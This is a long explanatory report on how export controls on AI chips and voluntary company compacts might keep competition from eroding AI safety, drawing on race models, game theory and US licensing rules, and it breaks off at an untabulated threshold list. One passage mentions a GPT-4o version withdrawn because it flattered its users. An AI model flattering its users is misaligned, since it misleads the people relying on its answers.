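# Export controls and voluntary company compacts as ways to stop AI competition from eroding safety

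## Dual-use AI, races to the bottom and the two tools

Export controls and voluntary company compacts are two ways to keep competition over artificial intelligence (AI) from eroding developers' safety precautions. An export control is a law that bans sending listed goods, software or knowledge to certain destinations or users without a licence. Governments use these controls to hold back foreign rivals. A compact is an agreement in which several firms voluntarily accept the same or similar obligations, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities before release. Firms join partly so that none loses ground to the others by being careful.

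### Dual-use AI

"Dual-use" is a term from export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs most American export controls, applies it to items that have both civil uses and military, terrorist or mass-destruction uses. Many such items are not weapons. The University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* lists the ten categories of the department's control list, including nuclear materials, lasers, electronics and computers. The control list covers hardware, software and "technology", which here means know-how.

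AI can be dual-use in each of these forms. The same data-centre chip can train a model that answers a bank's customers or one that picks out targets in drone footage. A model that is good at programming can find flaws in a hospital's software for people who will fix them or people who will break in. An engineer who knows how to get the usual result from half the usual number of chips can apply that know-how equally well at a translation company or a military laboratory.

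AI is harder to police than most dual-use technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare AI with nuclear technology. Nuclear work is specialised and needs plants that outsiders can see. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector trying to tell them apart would have to pry into both military and commercial secrets. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, calls AI dual-use by definition because it is the ability to solve a very wide range of problems with software. His description is too broad for a narrow tool such as a spam filter, but it is about right for frontier models, the general-purpose models at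 or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

### Compute, weights and open-weight models

Developers build such models from data, algorithms and compute, which is the processing power used to train and run AI and comes mostly from specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has published the weights, it has no practical way to recall them.

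*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments try to control chips first. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and many people can use them at once. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips in large, power-hungry data centres, which are hard to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips to uranium in the nuclear age, the one input that states could track and withhold. The comparison has limits, because better algorithms and chips keep changing how much hardware a given result requires. Sastry and colleagues also warn that small, specialised military systems may need too little compute for such controls to catch.

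### Races to the bottom

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its safeguards because its rivals have done so or might, leaving all of them worse protected. Suppose two developers each test a new model for eight weeks. One cuts its testing to four weeks, releases first and starts to win the other's customers. The second then cuts to four weeks too, which leaves them level again but with half the testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the general case, in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and their relative positions stay about the same. This can happen without either developer being reckless, and expecting the first to cut its testing is enough to make the second do so.

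Ordinary competition is mostly welcome. Companies that compete on price or accuracy leave their customers better off, and they may also compete on safety if buyers want reliable systems or courts hold careless firms liable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point against the idea that competition always reduces safety. Competition can reduce safety when the harm falls on people who are not party to the sale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes this as a market failure, because companies have less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

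In an arms race, by contrast, states build up capabilities because each fears what the other is building. Both could in principle guard their growing arsenals with great care, whereas in a race to the bottom protection falls. With AI the two may well occur together, though Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about how. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that uncertainty about what the other side can do drives arms races, so quick and visible progress might calm them. Brundage thinks speed itself makes people cut corners. Kreps's argument assumes that governments and rival firms can see a fair amount of each other's progress, but fierce competition gives them a reason to hide it.

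The things that competition can squeeze are fairly concrete:

- **Testing time.** Brundage reported in 2025 that developers were giving outside testers somewhere between a few days and a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months.
- **Security of model weights.** A thief who copies the weights gets the product of an enormous training run and can strip out its safeguards. Brundage cites RAND research that put frontier companies years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers.
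- **Limits on use.** A developer can refuse certain requests or certain customers, and a refused customer can go to a competitor.
- **Delayed release.** Holding a model back for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious firms, as Bengio and colleagues note.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to competition. Brundage grants that testing may have become shorter partly because companies had become better at it. But he argues that they should then have been catching more of the known faults before release, and he points to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the company had to withdraw because it flattered its users. His argument is sensible but rests on a handful of cases. Game-theoretic models offer some support for the link between competition and weaker safety, as does a laboratory experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*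 (2026), players who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option.

States can be in the same position as firms. Bengio and colleagues observe that a government may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow its own industry, especially if it believes other countries are not doing the same.

### The two tools compared

| | Export control | Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone who exports the listed items, such as a chipmaker | Only the firms that sign |
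| Who enforces it | The government, through licences and penalties | The signatories, any auditors they accept, and public opinion |
| Which rival it addresses | Developers and armed forces abroad | The other signatories |
| What it requires on safety | Nothing directly | Whatever safeguards the text lists |
| What a firm gains by breaking it | Sales to forbidden buyers | Speed, customers and lower costs |

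An export control restrains a seller in order to slow down somebody else. The American chip rules, for instance, bind Nvidia in order to hold back developers in China, who have promised nothing and have every reason to look for a way around the rules. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports two routes that worry American lawmakers: buying restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and using computers remotely. The first is diversion, the passing of controlled goods to a destination or user barred from having them. Limits on chip exports also do not make American developers more careful, since a developer could abandon safety testing altogether without breaking them.

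A compact is a promise among the rival firms whose behaviour it is meant to change. If they all keep it, none falls behind the others by being cautious. But a firm that stays out, or a foreign firm that wasn't invited, can still get ahead by being less cautious. Because compacts are voluntary, enforcement is also almost bound to be weak. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

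A compact also differs from a company safety framework, which is one firm's published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Several leading developers have also adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over the long run.

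Hendrycks and colleagues want to track chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states. Against a rival great power, they rely mostly on deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. They have little faith in voluntary pauses by industry, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance and will pursue it whatever companies agree to.

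### The main actors

The US government has several conflicting roles. It writes the chip rules, wants AI for its own armed forces, and brought the companies together for the 2026 accord. The Chinese government is a target of the chip rules and has its own developers to promote. According to figures in Bengio and colleagues, 64.5% of the notable AI models that appeared in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

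Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips at the centre of the export dispute. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply fully (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His principles for American leadership in AI include running the world's AI infrastructure on American technology, which is a reason to sell widely. They also include giving America the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, which is a reason to hold some back. According to Mollman, Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written statement, Huang adds that no company can stop smuggling alone, and that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them there.

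The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five signed the accord, as did Nvidia. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best-known Chinese developers. Some of these companies foresaw the problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, on the danger that the last stages of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

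### How experts rate the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

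One of the 24 was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe, error-prone systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from it at 16.6% if governments and companies continue as they are, and at about 7% if they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

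In these estimates, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower bar. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues caution that such people may be more worried than most and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. Racing is also hard to compare with weapons or dangerous capabilities because it does harm mostly by making other risks worse, so the percentages can't simply be added up. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

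The drop from 16.6% to 7% is proportionally steeper than the drops for dangerous capabilities or for weapons and cyberattacks, but it is weak evidence that racing is one of the easier problems to fix. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the "pragmatic" efforts vague, so we can't tell whether anyone was picturing chip controls or company compacts, and they did not ask which measures would work. In the written comments, one expert thought that developers could cool the race with "a little bit of coordination", perhaps through a jointly owned insurer that would let them police one another, but was less sure about international coordination. Another expected firms to release products they knew to be harmful, as carmakers and chemical companies had done.

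Those two experts disagree about what companies do when caution costs them money. The value of both tools depends on the answer, because breaking either one can be profitable. A smuggler can profit from every restricted chip that reaches a forbidden buyer, and a developer that skips a month of testing may win customers or a military contract ahead of a more careful competitor.

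## How competition wears down safety, and what each tool changes

A firm's gain from breaking a compact or a chip rule depends on how close its rivals are, how much it minds losing to them, and how long it can cheat before anyone notices. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of all three. These models are too simple to predict what a particular company will do, but they help identify what a chip control or a compact would have to change.

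### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

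A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting, so a team has less to gain by skimping on precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of the n teams reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), capped at 1. Below that cap, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves safety.

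If everyone's capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is enmity. Staying behind is at least as good when s is at most Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's AI works only 30% of the time. Halving the enmity raises this to 60%.

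Putting μ = 2 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to gamble. This result comes partly from the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that a better score only improves the odds of winning. They find that public knowledge is then usually safer than private knowledge, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. Private knowledge is safer only when a small lead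 is nearly enough to decide the race.

In this model, chip controls are meant to increase Δ. A compact might lower e if the signatories come to trust each other or share discoveries, and a merger lowers n.

The model also assumes that the race has a single finish line, which may be wrong. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that companies that enter a market second can often profit from the pioneer's research. If being first is worth little, companies have little reason to cut corners on safety to get there.

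### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Askell and her co-authors reduce the problem to two companies, each of which either keeps up an acceptable level of safety work or doesn't. What happens next depends on the payoffs. Here are two invented sets, showing what one firm earns:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** firm cheats | 5 | 1 |
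| **Stag hunt:** firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| **Stag hunt:** firm cheats | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm earns more by cheating whatever its rival does. Even firms that trust each other therefore cheat, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3 by complying. In the stag hunt, a firm does best by complying if its rival complies too, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the rival. If p is the probability that the rival complies, complying earns 3p on average and cheating earns 2p + (1 − p), so the firm should comply when p is above one half.

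Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a bigger reward for mutual caution, a smaller loss for a firm that is cautious when the other isn't, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse outcome when everyone cheats. A compact with inspections mainly increases trust, and one with penalties reduces the gain from cheating. An export control can reduce the loss a cautious firm suffers when a foreign competitor isn't cautious.

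In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue that which game AI companies are playing depends on the size of the danger. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from a better model, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops, which makes the game a stag hunt. They quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, both were describing a stag hunt. But their statements are weak evidence, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to think it was in a stag hunt.

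A second model by the same economists, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows how both racing and pacing can be stable. Pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work can keep up. In the model, two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, and both firms would be better off pacing. In one worked example from that middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. That 1.5% loss is enough to keep it from slowing down alone.

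If the risk is low enough, the two firms in this model prefer the race. Any harm then falls on outsiders, and the firms have no self-interested reason to sign a compact. Firms may also disagree about the risk. A firm that thinks the danger is small will race whatever a worried competitor does, and the competitor knows this.

### When a repeated agreement holds

Companies interact repeatedly, so each can punish the others for cheating. A company's payoff is T if it cheats alone, R if all comply and P if all cheat. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a company gives the next period relative to this one. Suppose cheating takes k periods to detect and the agreement then collapses for good.

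A firm that always complies earns R in every period, worth R/(1 − d) in total. A cheat earns T for k periods and P ever after, worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Compliance pays if the first total is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the prisoner's dilemma from the table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. To comply, the firm therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.50 if detection takes one period, 0.71 if it takes two and 0.79 if it takes three. At d = 0.75, complying is worth 12. Cheating is worth 8 with k = 1, 11 with k = 2 and 13.25 with k = 3, so the firm complies when detection takes one or two periods and cheats when it takes three.

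Foreign competition can lower R. Suppose firms that comply lose customers to an unrestrained rival abroad, and R falls from 3 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. The right-hand side rises to 0.75, so a discount factor of 0.75 is now barely enough even when detection takes a single period. An export control can keep R higher by holding the foreign rival back, which makes a domestic compact easier to sustain. This is probably the clearest way one tool supports the other.

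An expected final prize weakens the agreement by reducing the value of future cooperation and making cheating more tempting. If ordinary impatience gives d = 0.95 and each period carries a 20% chance that a breakthrough settles the contest, the effective d is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. That is high enough for k = 2 but too low for k = 3. If a better chance at the prize also adds 8 points to each period of undetected cheating, T becomes 13 and the right-hand side becomes 10/12, or 0.83. The agreement then fails even if detection takes only one period. And if everyone knows which round will be the last, no one can punish cheating in that round, so no one expects compliance in it, and the same reasoning then rules out compliance in the round before. Askell and colleagues make the related point that very rapid progress makes a repeated game more like a single round.

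Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how strong the pull of the prize is. Three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months. Under a common rule on how much compute goes into research, they would take 69. If commercial leadership stopped being a prize, that alone would close 69% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when the risk at full speed is 25%, and over 90% when it is 75%. (These shares shrink to 44% and 65% if one averages over the order in which the model removes the prize and the other source of racing, which is that each firm bears only part of the risk it creates.)

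Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, and sets the strength of the contest so that the firms choose to race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that companies race because of the prize, but it gives an idea of how strong the prize would have to be if they do. Gan's finding that an agreement about audits doesn't change the incentive to go faster depends less on the exact numbers. Gan applies this finding to the White House accord, which has four layers of safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. The audits could still reduce the danger at any given speed.

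In the continuous model, too, pacing lasts in the middle range of risk only if a firm's new capabilities become visible soon enough. A firm that secretly runs at full speed while its rival develops at half speed gains half a month of lead for every month it stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest putting outside evaluators inside the companies to track models before release. In their other paper, faster detection can at first make matters worse when trust is middling, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before it stops itself.

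### Firms that sign, cheat or stay out

The repeated game starts with every firm already in the agreement, but firms can also decline to join. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies that choice with an evolutionary model. Players in a large population meet in pairs, race for a prize much larger than anything they earn along the way, and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Working safely costs more, and in the main example unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, but an unsafe player loses everything if a disaster occurs.

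Two unsafe players reach the prize sooner than two safe ones, so as a group they do better unless the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. Each player has an extra reason to be unsafe, because an unsafe player facing a safe one gets there first and takes the whole prize. Safety therefore spreads by imitation only when the risk exceeds 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all players were safe, but most are unsafe.

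Han and colleagues then let players promise each other to be safe before a race. The promise counts only if both make it, and anyone who breaks it loses speed. When players can punish a cheat at little loss to themselves, those who promise, comply and punish come to dominate the lower part of the dilemma range. In the upper part, safe play dominates without promises. Below 33%, most players openly refuse to promise and nobody punishes them, which is good for the group. The main advantage of promises over a blanket penalty is that no regulator has to know in advance how dangerous the technology is.

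Much of this depends on signers working safely only with other signers and racing against everyone else, so a refuser can't exploit them. A real compact that required its members to be careful whatever outsiders did would lack this protection. The sanction is also severe, cutting a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. The White House accord, by comparison, sets no penalties.

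*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a milder substitute, in which buyers discover with some probability that a product is unsafe and refuse to use it. That could work for a faulty medical tool, but it would do less about dangers that buyers never see or that fall on other people.

The most awkward assumption is that the risk falls only on the unsafe player. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the basic model, makes this assumption, although it acknowledges that others may suffer as well. If a disaster hit everyone, the range in which unsafe racing is "collectively preferred" would shrink, and a company's open refusal to sign would look much less harmless.

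### The lead as a limit on delay

A lead is the time by which one developer or group of developers is ahead of the next. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead lets the winner be safer. The main argument for using export controls and compacts together is based on the same idea, with the lead measured in months.

Imagine two American firms, A and B, with B one month behind A. A foreign rival, F, is six months behind A. If A stops to do more testing, B draws level after a month, so one month is all that A can afford on its own. Now suppose A and B have a compact. A stops, B carries on until it has drawn level, and then both wait for another five months. F catches up with them at the end of the sixth. Together they can afford six months of delay, and neither has lost ground to the other. (The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has much the same shape, with the leader waiting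 while the follower catches up.)

What a control adds depends on how fast F moves. If F works at a fraction v of the speed at which the leaders were working, it needs 6/v months to cover the distance. Suppose chip controls cut its speed in half:

| | A and B don't coordinate | A and B keep a compact |
|---|---|---|
| F works at full speed | 1 month | 6 months |
| Controls halve F's speed | 1 month | 12 months |

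Without a compact, the controls don't help A, because B can still buy all the chips it wants. The compact alone provides six months, but its members can't extend that time by themselves. Controls imposed years earlier could also have widened the starting gap.

The assumption that the controls halve F's speed is generous. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so the controls would have to remove three quarters of F's research compute to slow it by half. F could also recover some of the lost speed by stealing model weights or copying published methods.

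Politicians and companies already argue in these terms. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who answered that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Both sides can accept the arithmetic in the table, but they disagree about whether the months are available to use, which depends on three assumptions.

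### Is the lead known?

A and B can use a six-month lead only if they know they have one. If the true gap is four months and they wait for six, F ends up two months ahead. A sensible firm will therefore keep some months in reserve, and it will keep more the less certain it is of the gap. Comparisons of released models are of limited help, since any developer may have something better that it hasn't released.

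Competitors who fear a rival tend to underestimate their own lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller urged a delay for more calculations and tests. The United States was far enough ahead to allow a delay, but the government pressed on, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

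Better intelligence would not always help. A and B could learn that F is only a few weeks behind, which would give them a reason to drop the delay altogether.

### Is it spent on safety?

Chip controls require no safety work, so a company could use its lead to win customers or get further ahead. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. That argument can support preserving the lead as well as giving up some of it for safety work, and a government that wants military superiority may regard a six-month wait as wasted time. Even in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the firms stand to lose everything in a disaster, a leader that is already far beyond what safety research can handle does best to keep racing.

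The value of a delay also depends on how much safety research gets done during it. In Gan's model, each month of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger still ahead by about 8%. At that rate, A's single month would remove 8% of the later danger, the six months about 40%, and twelve months about 64%. But existing models stay in use during the delay and carry their own risk, so if researchers learned nothing, the extra months would only add to that risk. The 8% is fitted to a scenario, and nobody has measured the real rate.

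*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models races between states and includes what economists call risk compensation. When a technology becomes safer, states are more willing to deploy it and may choose more dangerous versions than before. This can partly or wholly cancel out the progress in safety.

### Do rivals leave the pace alone?

The six-month estimate assumes that F keeps working at the same speed while A and B wait. If F works 50% faster, it catches up in four months, and if it doubles its speed, in three. A rival can speed up like this only if it wasn't already working as fast as it could. F might also go faster by dropping its own precautions, in which case the delay makes A's model safer and F's more dangerous.

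In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players leaned towards the unsafe option when they were behind, which is some evidence that competition erodes safety. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so attitudes to risk alone could not explain their choices. Participants in an experiment are very different from a government with a national AI programme, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar conclusion for states. If the state that is behind is weak or only moderately hostile, it avoids risky technology unless it catches up. If it is capable and very hostile, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared danger falls when it catches up. An export control that keeps such a rival just behind may be the worst case. To discourage the rival from cutting corners, the control would have to keep it so far behind that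 gambling was hopeless.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) extends the objection by arguing that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes the other side more likely to race. Supporters of an American sprint tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which China will race whatever anyone else does. If the paper is right, F's speed depends partly on what F thinks A and B are doing. Chip controls might reassure F if combined with a visible slowdown, but probably not if combined with talk of dominance.

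Some researchers have studied sharing discoveries instead of withholding them. In Gan's model, if every developer published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, though Gan notes that the findings would also reach foreign rivals. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a more selective bargain, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the pact is self-enforcing depends on the size of the gap between the two. But a strict export control could forbid the leader from sharing the technical knowledge that the bargain requires.

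## How controls on chips and chipmaking equipment work

American law controls chip exports through decisions about particular shipments, which depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The models discussed so far simplify a chip control to a single number, the amount by which it slows a foreign rival.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose a cloud-computing company in Malaysia orders a thousand H100s in December 2026. Nvidia designs this data-centre chip in California, and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it in Taiwan.

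Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, traces the government's power over such a sale to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which policymakers kept broad so that officials could apply it to new technologies. The Act puts dual-use goods under the Commerce Department, while the State Department licenses weapons and the Treasury runs sanctions. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the detailed regulations and can put a rule into force without first publishing a draft for comment. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defends this practice on the grounds that six months' notice of the first chip rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on equipment and parts.

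The chips in this order would go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. American law still applies under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that the rule has several versions, each with two tests: the product must be of a listed type, and it must be going to a listed country, use or user. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software, so an H100 meets the first test wherever it is made.

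US export controls can apply to goods shipped from outside the United States, including the kind of sensors used in phones and cars. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for shipping some $72 million worth of such sensors and car software from outside the United States to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without a licence.

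Next, the exporter classifies the item. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code, and the H100 falls under 3A090.a, the code for the most powerful AI chips. A server that contains H100s has its own code, 4A090, so a seller can't avoid the control by installing the chips in a server.

The code and the destination determine whether the sale needs a licence. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Sales of these chips to that group and to two other groups of countries of concern generally need a licence. Malaysia was outside all three, but on 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because chips sold there might end up somewhere else. So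 this order needs a licence. If the buyer were the Malaysian branch of an American company, the exporter could file reports instead.

Licence requirements also depend on who owns the buyer. A company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for these chips even in countries where other buyers don't. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed this, as described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) points out a remaining gap, which is that Chinese companies inside the United States can buy the chips without a licence.

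The exporter must also check the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutes that the Bureau considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Officials normally refuse licences for buyers on it. A listed company could easily evade the restrictions by setting up a subsidiary with a new name, so in September 2025 the Bureau extended them to any company at least half owned by listed ones. About six weeks later, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that change until 9 November 2026, with the option of extending the suspension.

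Even when the code, the country and the name raise no problem, a sale can need a licence because of what the exporter knows about how the product will be used. The regulations count awareness that a restricted use is highly probable as knowledge, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking. For the Malaysian order, the exporter would have to find out whether the cloud company planned to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, which the November 2026 rule also restricts.

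When an exporter applies for a license, officials start with a presumption for or against approval. Under the 2023 rule, they generally approved sales unless the buyer or its parent company was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, in which case they generally refused. Since January 2026, they have decided case by case on Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips.

Much of this work falls to private companies, which decide whether a licence is necessary before any official sees the order. McGuire thinks Nvidia's troubles with diversion illustrate the risk of leaving enforcement to firms that profit from the sale. Penalties are supposed to correct for that. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines through its Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The fine was the legal maximum,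 twice the value of the goods. But the shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, and a fine that arrives four years later might not deter a company that discounts the future heavily, like the impatient firms in the repeated game.

### Why officials control chips instead of data or algorithms

Chips are easier to regulate because they are scarce physical objects and, less obviously, because they can be measured, a property Sastry and colleagues call quantifiability. A licence rule has to define what it covers, and it can define chips by their published speed. An inspector can also count how many are in a crate. There is no comparable unit for a useful dataset or a clever algorithm.

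According to Cremean, American controls on AI software have been narrow because much of it is open-source and officials doubted that broader controls would work. She expects even efficient controls on hardware to bring limited benefits. Under the Act, officials must also weigh what foreigners can develop themselves, how a control affects American research, and whether it limits the spread of the technology. A chip that a Chinese factory can already make in large numbers is a poor candidate for control on all three counts.

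### How the rules measure a chip

The first chip rule, in October 2022, covered chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The October 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange threshold and added a measure called performance density, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes.

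The control list entry, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defines total processing performance, or TPP, as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can theoretically do each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which by convention counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Datasheets normally count both operations already, so TPP is then the advertised trillions of operations per second times the bit length. Chips often work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds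 comparable. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its highest score counts. Extra speed from skipping zeros in the data, which manufacturers often advertise, doesn't count.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. (Only dies with modern non-planar transistors count.) A data-centre chip falls under the control if it fits any row of this table:

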